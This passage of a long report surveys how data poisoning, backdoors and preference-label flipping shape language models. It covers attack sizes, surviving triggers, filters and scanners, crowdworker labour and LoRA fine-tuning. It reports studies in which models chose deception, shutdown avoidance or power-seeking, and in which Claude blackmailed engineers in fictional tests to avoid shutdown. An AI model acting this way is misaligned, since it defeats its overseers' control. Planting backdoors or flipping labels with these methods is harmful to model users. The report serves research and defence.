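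Someone who knows which sources a dataset uses is more likely to get text into it than someone commenting at random. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in the copies used for datasets, which would be about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma. Wikipedia's editors may reverse a bad edit within the hour, but the edit remains in any copy made before then.

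Governments can also get text into training sets by publishing a great deal of it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found pages from the network and signs that language models had learned from them. The best evidence of an effect concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced state-coordinated news from open training sets to commercial chatbots. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, such news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set based on Common Crawl. Commercial models could reproduce phrases from it, and when the researchers trained a model on more of it, the model's output changed. Most of the study's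 audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete these phrases at substantially higher rates than the models in the study.

### How much text it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. Until recently, most researchers assumed so, which would have made large models safer because they train on more text. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

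Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those in the two larger sizes, trained on the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double the usual amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

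A set of 100 poisoned documents wasn't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. These included one where the trigger switched the output from English to German and another that planted the backdoor during fine-tuning.

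The likely reason is that nothing else in the data contains the trigger, so another billion clean documents add nothing that contradicts the 250.

Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found

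Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. This depends on the share of bad text, so a fixed amount does less harm as the training set grows. A simple argument suggests that *a* should be 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in its error, where the ground is nearly flat, so a nudge of size ε raises the error by only about ε². The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The explanation that Halder and colleagues propose is that models learn a lot from rare, extreme examples, which the simple argument ignores.

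The 250-document result is easy to overstate. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic noted that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or get round safety training. The company also thought that attackers' main difficulty had always been getting any documents into the training set, rather than the number they needed. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

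That last point weakens a calculation by Graf and colleagues, who combined the figure of 250 documents with their own inclusion rate and concluded that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 such comments contain around 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. Neither study tested whether that little text would work.

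### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning after pre-training can weaken what a model learned from web text. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't put their models through realistic fine-tuning.

Graf and colleagues did fine-tune their models, and they planted text closer to what a company might want. They wrote short texts favouring one firm over a rival, for example Citroen over Renault, and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which these made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. They measured how often each model rated a new sentence favouring Citroen as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. A model trained without the planted texts did so a little over half the time.

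At the 0.1% rate, pre-training shifted this by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the 65-million-parameter model, about 40% of its original size, and to less than 15% in models with 709 million parameters or more. When the texts were plain prose without question and answer labels, almost none of the shift remained in the two largest models.

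The lowest rate, 0.001%, is the most relevant to an individual. At that rate, the larger models were more sensitive before fine-tuning. The shift was 3 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, where 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning. For the largest model, the rate meant roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 short comments in the final dataset. If one posted comment in 25 reaches that dataset, a Citroen enthusiast would have to post about 260,000 comments to gain those 2.3 points, and most site owners would treat them as spam long before the last one was posted.

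In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. It survived all the later training and was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

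The two results may be compatible. Fine-tuning conversations contain many comparisons and recommendations, so they can easily change a general preference, but they contain no examples of the trigger, so they don't correct the response to it. The models in both studies were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The amount of text matters here too. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, well beyond what one person could slip into a crawl. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, with the less effective kind of trigger. The agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 tries. That was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, so the figure is mostly noise around a very weak effect.

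### Correcting the record

A person can write or correct reference material openly and without using a trigger. Wikipedia is the obvious place to start, because developers deliberately include it in datasets and often train their quality filters to favour text that resembles it. Wikipedia asks people with a personal or commercial interest in a subject to propose changes on the article's discussion page and let others make them. Correcting an article also helps human readers immediately, whether or not a model ever learns from it.

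Experiments on false statements give some idea of which corrections work. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on false claims about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. After training on 1,000 statements per country, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cards based on the answers. The false city came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Training on a falsehood can therefore change most of a model's direct answers but have only a modest effect on decisions that depend on the same fact.

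Removing the false text and training on something else didn't help. In one set of runs, answers naming the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. But where the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the falsehood scored 88.4% after the same correction. Where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The web is more like this second case, because errors there usually appear alongside correct pages. Someone who finds an error therefore has good reason to publish the right answer as well as ask for the error to be removed.

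The wording of a correction matters as much as the figures in it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but the police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and prompted it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of the 36 answers included the claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text, and only seven of those 15 gave the number 183.

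They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but said "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages that described charges never produced it, even with the inflated figure of 183. Correcting only the number would therefore have left the more important error in place.

The false text made up a much larger share of all these models' training data than it would on the open web. In the bushfire test, it was 1.76% of the training tokens. So the results are better evidence about what kind of correction to write than about how much one corrected page will change a model's output.

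### Writing about AI itself

Language models also learn how AI systems behave from web text about AI, much of which is science fiction or discussion of what could go wrong. Some researchers suspect that this text makes models behave worse, because a model continuing a story about an AI assistant draws on the AI characters in its training data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. The test used four models of 6.9 billion parameters and thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, avoid shutdown or gain power against its developers' wishes. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented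 documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

The good examples had a more general effect than the bad ones. On questions from a separate textbook, which the added documents had not covered, the good examples cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. The benefit also persisted after fine-tuning. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, the model with bad examples did slightly better than the ordinary model, so this experiment gives novelists little reason to avoid writing about dangerous AI.

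In each case the added documents made up about 1% of the training text, or roughly 5.5 billion tokens. That is about as much text as 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. One writer's stories would be a tiny part of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that such text matters much. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pre-training has a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with the training that follows, and that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. An OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, partly supports this. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice and colleagues had released. Good and bad examples had the expected effects on the original multiple-choice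 questions. After training in reasoning, however, the difference largely disappeared in tests with realistic conversations and computer tasks. On one test, the model trained on bad examples did better.

Anthropic had more success. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It concludes that Claude's safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on expectations from pre-training, most likely learned from science fiction. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of document lasted through later reinforcement learning. This fits part of the AI Futures Project's argument,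 that fiction matters most where later training has left a gap.

Kutasov and colleagues clearly reduced misaligned behaviour by training on stories alone, using only 14 million tokens, or about 100 novels' worth of text. This small amount was enough because they trained on the stories separately, after pre-training, so other text didn't dilute them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a similar effect from fine-tuning on very short stories. When helpful characters in the stories turned harmful after an insult, the assistant began to respond to insults in the same way.

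People outside a laboratory may therefore have more effect by offering developers a ready-made collection of documents than by scattering stories around the web. OpenAI trained on the documents that Tice and colleagues had published to see whether their method would work in a model like its own, but the effect mostly didn't last. Advocates have begun to prepare such collections. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2,500 generated documents that connect being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals, without telling the model to care about animals. This kind of influence is much more open than poisoning because a developer has to choose to use the collection.

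### How operators screen the data

An operator can reduce the risk of poisoning by taking more text from sources it trusts and less from anonymous ones. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, or removing comments before training. This would stop most planted comments, but it would also lose useful discussions, including corrections that readers post under inaccurate articles. Relying on trusted sources doesn't help when one of them changes owners or accepts a bad edit. State media are a harder problem because they look like ordinary news and, in some languages, make up a large share of the news available.

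Filters can remove text that looks like spam or nonsense. Most judge whole documents, so a false comment can get through if the article above it looks legitimate. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as suspect. If a small fixed number of documents is enough to create a backdoor, a filter has to catch nearly every such document. For example, if 1,000 of the gibberish documents reach a filter that catches 75% of them, the remaining 250 are still enough.

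Filtering can fail even when the defender knows about the attack in advance. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters and paraphrasing on poisoned fine-tuning data, sometimes giving the defender full knowledge of the method and its target, and found that the poison could survive. With subtler kinds of poisoning, each example may look normal on its own.

Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, works against someone who posts the same page on hundreds of sites. In the HALFLIFE analysis, however, it removed none of the planted comments, which were on pages that were otherwise different. Rewording each copy also evades deduplication, and a language model can do that cheaply.

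Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, so rewriting would probably have stopped the 250-document attack. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in only 6.7%, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase should keep the meaning, and a rewriting model usually can't distinguish false claims from true ones, so it may preserve a false claim and even make it read better.

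Inspecting the trained model is the last chance to find poison before release. Ordinary benchmarks are little use for finding it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general tests after pre-training, against 58.3% for a clean one. Specialised scanners try to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, of up to 70 billion parameters, for testing these scanners. It scores a scanner on whether the scanner recovers the planted trigger, since an auditor often has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

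Scanners of this kind rely on finding a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran one published method on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appeared whenever they did a certain task, with no special phrase in the input. The method flagged none of them, and caught only two of four models that did have a trigger. A false story about arson or a preference for Citroen has no trigger either. To find those, an auditor has to think of the subject first and then ask about it in several ways, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision, as the capital-city experiments showed.

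## Labelling and rating data as a crowdworker

Crowdworkers are paid to outline pedestrians in videos, write example answers or choose the better of two chatbot replies. Their work is far more likely to reach a training set than a comment on a crawled page, which has about a 4% chance, because the operator ordered it for training. Few people outside a developer's own staff have such direct influence on a model, but the operator chooses the questions, writes the instructions and can discard the answers.

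### How a judgement becomes behaviour

When someone labels a photograph "cyclist", the model learns to give that answer. Chatbot ratings influence a model less directly, and they start from the operator's instructions about what counts as a better answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers producing training data to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeller who followed those instructions carefully passed on OpenAI's priorities as well as their own.

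OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. To learn from the pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every answer a hidden score *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each half the time. A gap of 1 means that 73% choose the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do.

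The reward model, which estimates these scores, is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the result of perfect training:

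π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/τ)

Here π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after training. The number τ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, so a smaller τ gives the scores more influence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula above so that an answer's score equals τ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

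P(A preferred to B) = σ(τ log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − τ log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

Everything on the right comes from the language model, so a developer can train it directly on the labels. In theory, DPO and training with a reward model produce the same model. In practice, DPO learns only from the answers in the dataset, while a reward model also scores new ones.

### Who does the work in 2026

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides labellers into generalists, who work on large everyday datasets, and experts such as doctors and lawyers. Generalists in Kenya have earned as little as $2 an hour for work that pays $10 to $25 in the United States. Many don't know whom they work for. Some Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks didn't know that Scale AI owned it, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Labellers can't easily steer a model on purpose if they don't know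 which model it is or what it is for.

Some experts are offered high pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train models. Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of a report by The Information. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be roughly $410 million in six months. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models improve, though his company sells that knowledge and he was announcing a $750 million investment in that business.

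Spending is a poor guide to the number of judgements, however. The price of one hour with that attorney would pay a labeller on $2 an hour for 200 hours, so generalists may still produce most of the labels. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that nearly everyone Koebler spoke to in Nairobi early in the year had done labelling or content moderation or knew someone who had.

AI models also do some of the rating. In 2022 Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, while people still judged which was more helpful. For UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset from 2023, GPT-4 did all the scoring. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria and a model applied them, so a physician's judgement affects every answer the model grades by that criterion. Leading developers rarely publish how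 much of their preference data comes from people, so outsiders can't tell how far AI has replaced human raters. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, where a program can check whether the AI finished a task, to replace human feedback for some kinds of work.

### One bad vote in three

Operators often give the same item to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose three labellers each answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

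0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If one of the three labellers always answers wrongly, the majority is right only when the other two are both right, so its accuracy falls to 0.8² = 64%. That is worse than the 80% accuracy of one honest labeller. With five labellers, one of them always wrong, the majority is right about 82% of the time, but the operator pays for five answers to do slightly better than one honest labeller.

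A two-to-one vote doesn't show why the third worker disagreed. That worker may hold a different view, have been in a hurry, have pasted in a chatbot's answer, or be trying to change the model. Each of these reasons affects the model differently.

Even selected labellers often disagree in good faith. The contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some disagreement is related to labellers' politics. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The operator's choice of labellers for such a task therefore partly determines what the model learns.

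Careless work often results from working conditions. Labellers in Venezuela and Colombia described strict timers that left no time for bathroom breaks, and Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of US data workers. Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If 90% of people prefer answer A and a tenth of all labels are flipped by accident, 82% of the recorded votes still favour A, and the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. Shortcuts do more harm than random mistakes because they all push the model in the same direction, as when a tired rater always picks the longer answer and so teaches the model to ramble.

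Labellers who use AI can cause a similar problem. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a later experiment, they roughly halved such use by asking workers not to do it and by making copying and pasting harder. A chatbot may well be more accurate than a rushed worker, but when several workers use the same one, their mistakes are no longer independent. If two of the three labellers above paste in the same answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time, and the operator could have bought those answers from the chatbot for much less.

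### Flipping preferences on purpose

The early experiments on poisoned human feedback gave the attacker a lot of freedom. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr imagined a labeller who adds a secret trigger to prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Corrupting the language model trained with that reward model was harder and took about 5% of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported a similar difference in 2024. Their attack needed at least 4% of the data against reinforcement learning but as little as 0.5% against DPO.

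Most paid raters can only say which answer is better and can't edit the prompts or the answers. Kusaka and colleagues tested an attack within these limits using RLHFPoison, a 2024 method that flips labels to make a model's answers longer. They flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets and trained three models on each with DPO. Answers became 25% to 44% longer with one dataset and 55% to 163% longer with the other.

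A small share of labels can have such a large effect because raters are often almost evenly split. If 52% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, switching five of every hundred votes to the longer one cuts the shorter answer's share to 47%, and it loses its majority. An answer that 90% prefer would still have 85% after the same change.

Kusaka and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. A reward model represents each answer as a few thousand numbers, called features. When a dataset has many more pairs than features, different sets of flips can change the scores in the same way, and an attacker can choose the smallest. This cut the number of flips by 8% to 30%, though the 30% cut also halved the effect, making answers 27% longer instead of 55%. In a third dataset, with fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

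*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), analyses how an attacker could flip preference labels to produce a particular model. It studies simple "log-linear" policies, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. With these policies, flipping a given label pushes training by the same amount and in the same direction at every stage. The attacker therefore needs a set of pairs whose pushes add up to the push towards the target model. If *g* is the training gradient at the target (roughly, how hard the clean data pulls away from it) and β is DPO's strength setting, the attack needs at least ‖*g*‖/(2β) flips. A more distant target usually takes more flips to reach, and some targets can't be reached with any number of flips.

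On real preference data from Reddit, the researchers found attacks that flipped 7 of 50 pairs (14%) and 10 of 401 (2.5%). They had planted a set of flips that worked and then checked whether their algorithms could find it again, so these percentages are not measured minimums. The experiment does show that an attacker who knows the data can find the right pairs quickly, in under a second for the 50-pair dataset.

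Both 2025–26 attacks assume that the attacker can see the whole dataset and flip any label in it, but a real labeller sees only the pairs that the platform assigns. One labeller would also struggle to flip enough labels. The larger of the datasets that Kusaka and colleagues poisoned has 160,800 pairs, so 5% is 8,040 flips. At two minutes each, these would take one person nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and that assumes the person deliberately mislabels every pair and every pair is useful to the attack. Small projects are more vulnerable because each labeller supplies a larger share of the data. About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, so each supplied 2.5% of it on average, more than the 0.5% that was enough in the most favourable DPO experiment.

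Flipping preference labels also works without a trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that change only the labels and affect the model's response to ordinary inputs. Trigger scanners don't detect these attacks, so operators mostly try to catch bad labels before training.

### Checking the labellers

The most common check is to mix in test questions whose answers the operator already knows. Suppose a platform asks 20 questions with two possible answers each and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 14 right. About 94% of people who guess at random will fail. About 9% of honest labellers who are right 80% of the time will also fail, and some of them will lose their income because of bad luck. Test questions also work badly where there is no agreed answer, because a labeller can fail by disagreeing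 with whoever wrote the test. Someone who is deliberately poisoning the data can pass by recognising the test questions and answering them correctly.

Giving each item to more people multiplies the cost, as the five-labeller example shows. Operators can get more from the same answers by estimating how reliable each person is. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients:

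1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with these guesses to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the reliable labellers.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

For questions with two equally likely answers, a labeller who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weight is 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time and zero for someone who guesses. It is negative for someone who is usually wrong, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. The labeller who always lied in the earlier example would become the most useful of the three, because the operator could reverse all their answers.

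Weighting labellers by their estimated reliability works only if most of them are better than chance and each has answered enough questions. It also assumes that each person is about equally reliable on every question, which a poisoner can exploit. A labeller who answers 98% of items honestly, with the usual 80% accuracy, and lies on the other 2%, all about one subject, is still right 78.4% of the time overall, so their answers on that subject keep nearly full weight.

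Other defences change the training to limit the effect of bad labels that get through. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much each pair could affect training if somebody had flipped its label, without trying to work out which labels are false. They then remove the *K* most influential pairs or give them less weight, where *K* is the largest number of flips they expect.

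The paper tested this defence by flipping 48,000 of 160,000 labels, which it describes as a severe stress test and not an estimate of how common attacks are. Deviation measured how far the trained model had moved from one trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, removing pairs reduced the deviation from 0.155 to 0.018. That is close to the best case for the defence, because the attacker had chosen the kind of pair that the defence removes. Removing pairs helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target, reducing the deviation from 0.130 to 0.118 when the versions with and without removal both used a penalty that kept the model near its starting point.

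The defence discards good data. The most influential pairs tend to be those whose two answers differ most, so the model learns a lot from honest labels on them. The operator also has to guess *K*. Guessing too low voids the mathematical guarantee, while guessing too high discards more honest labels. When attacks were small, the defence could move the model further from the clean result than the attack did.

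### Disagreement that is not error

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes another robust training method, which uses the content of each pair to estimate how likely its label is to have been flipped. The method assumes that people's choices reflect one "general human intention model" and that noise usually comes from outside influences. That is reasonable for a misplaced click, but if a tenth of raters consistently find a joke insulting and the rest do not, the method cannot represent two sincere views and may treat the smaller group's labels as corrupted.

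Ordinary training can erase a minority view even when the operator keeps every label. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, perfect training with τ = 0.1, the value Kusaka and colleagues used, would make A about 4,800 times as likely as B. The model would then almost never give the answer that 30% of labellers preferred. Real training stops well short of that, but it moves the model in the same direction. Taking a majority vote first makes matters worse, because it removes the preferences for B from the reward model's training data.

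Some methods preserve disagreement between annotators. In 2022 Davani and colleagues trained one model to predict each annotator's label separately, so that the operator could combine the predictions later or use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed the same year, lets a developer choose whose views should count. For example, a moderation team might pick a jury in which half the members belong to the group a comment is about, and the model predicts how that jury would vote. The juries practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications. For preference data, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the answer.

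These methods need many labels from each person and a record of who gave them, sometimes with their age, race or politics, which creates a risk for the labellers. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, by Kaushik, Lipton and London, describes a study in which Geva and colleagues used published datasets with anonymous worker numbers to train models to predict which worker had written an item. Kaushik and colleagues think that people who merely label data are best seen as extra research staff. Labellers become research subjects once somebody studies them, but they may not count as subjects under US rules if one team collects the data and another analyses it.

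Even if a system records every minority view, the operator still decides how much each view counts. Labellers who want a say in that decision, or in how the operator treats them, have to get it by means other than labelling.

### Organising and refusing

One labeller who refuses a task usually changes very little. On Remotasks, an unfinished task goes back into the pool, so the operator can still get the label from another worker. Refusing can still protect the labeller. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography in Kenya and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He stopped working for AI companies and is now secretary general of the country's Data Labelers Association.

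Organised workers have made some gains in pay and representation. Google's search raters at the contractor Appen earned about $10 an hour until January 2023, when a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union helped raise their pay to at least $14. In Germany, workers have set up works councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus, as Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. A German works council has a legal say over technology that monitors employees, which could include the timers that push labellers to hurry. Content moderators in Spain have held their first strikes.

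Workers in Kenya have found it harder to get results. In May 2024, 97 data labellers, moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden about pay below $2 an hour and the violent material they had to watch. Nearly two years later, Koebler found the Data Labelers Association still campaigning for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, which make it risky for workers even to share their experiences with each other. Companies can also move the work elsewhere. When Remotasks left Kenya, workers there said it owed them for hours they had already worked.

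Data Workers United, a network launched in late November 2026, partly responds to that. More than a hundred people joined its first online meeting, and the network plans to spend two years connecting labellers across countries and supporting their disputes. If workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela made the same demands, an operator would gain less by moving work from one country to another. Expert raters may have more bargaining power, because an operator can't replace a specialist physician as easily as someone who outlines pedestrians. They can also afford to turn work down, although they have less reason to when it pays $400 an hour.

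## Training or modifying the model yourself

The people who train a model choose the questions that labellers answer, decide how much the answers count and can change the model again afterwards. They are either the operator's staff or outsiders who download an open-weight model (one whose parameters, or weights, the developer has published) and change their own copy.

| What a builder can change | An operator's staff | An outsider with an open-weight model |
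|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | The sources for every stage of training and how much each one counts | The fine-tuning data only |
| Objective | What training rewards and penalises | The same, for any further training |
| Code | The software that trains and runs the model | Their own software |
| Weights | The copy that all the operator's users share | Their own copy, and any that people download from them |
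| System prompt | The standing instructions before every user's question | The instructions in their own installation |

Large companies usually divide the work in the staff column among several teams, so few employees can change everything in it. But an employee who controls even one row has far more influence than a member of the public. The Citroen enthusiast would have to post about 260,000 comments, of which about two megabytes of text would survive filtering. An engineer who prepares the data could add that text as a single file, then test whether the change worked and try again.

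Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on an attacker's data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A model poisoner can rewrite the objective or edit the weights directly, so they don't need to influence the model through training examples.

### Building a model on local terms

Agnew and colleagues consider adapting a technology to local needs even more important than refusing it. They trace the phrase "technologies of resistance" to a description of Native Americans who redesigned imported cloth to strengthen their own culture. They think designing for resistance works best when the designers are the people who need it.

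Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has trained its own speech recognition model. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences. According to Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days. Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku later used, reports that the model transcribes the language with 92% accuracy.

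Te Hiku shares its data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Organisations may use the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass the benefits back to Māori. The licence can't stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its Whisper model, which also transcribes te reo Māori, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. But Te Hiku can correct its own model and decide who uses it without asking OpenAI.

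Most groups can't record hundreds of hours of speech or train a model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one is much cheaper. A common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of numbers, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), so that the layer uses

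*W* + *BA*

The two thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. A variant called QLoRA also stores *W* at four bits per number, which shrinks the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for many gaming computers to hold.

A support group for trans people could use this method to train a model to stop using its members' former names, an outcome that Agnew and colleagues found existing tools neglect. As with unlearning, the model might still use the names when a question is rephrased. The change also affects only the group's own copy of the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on even harmless examples could weaken a chatbot's safety training, so the group would need to test the model's safety as well as its use of names.

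### Refusing work and tampering with it

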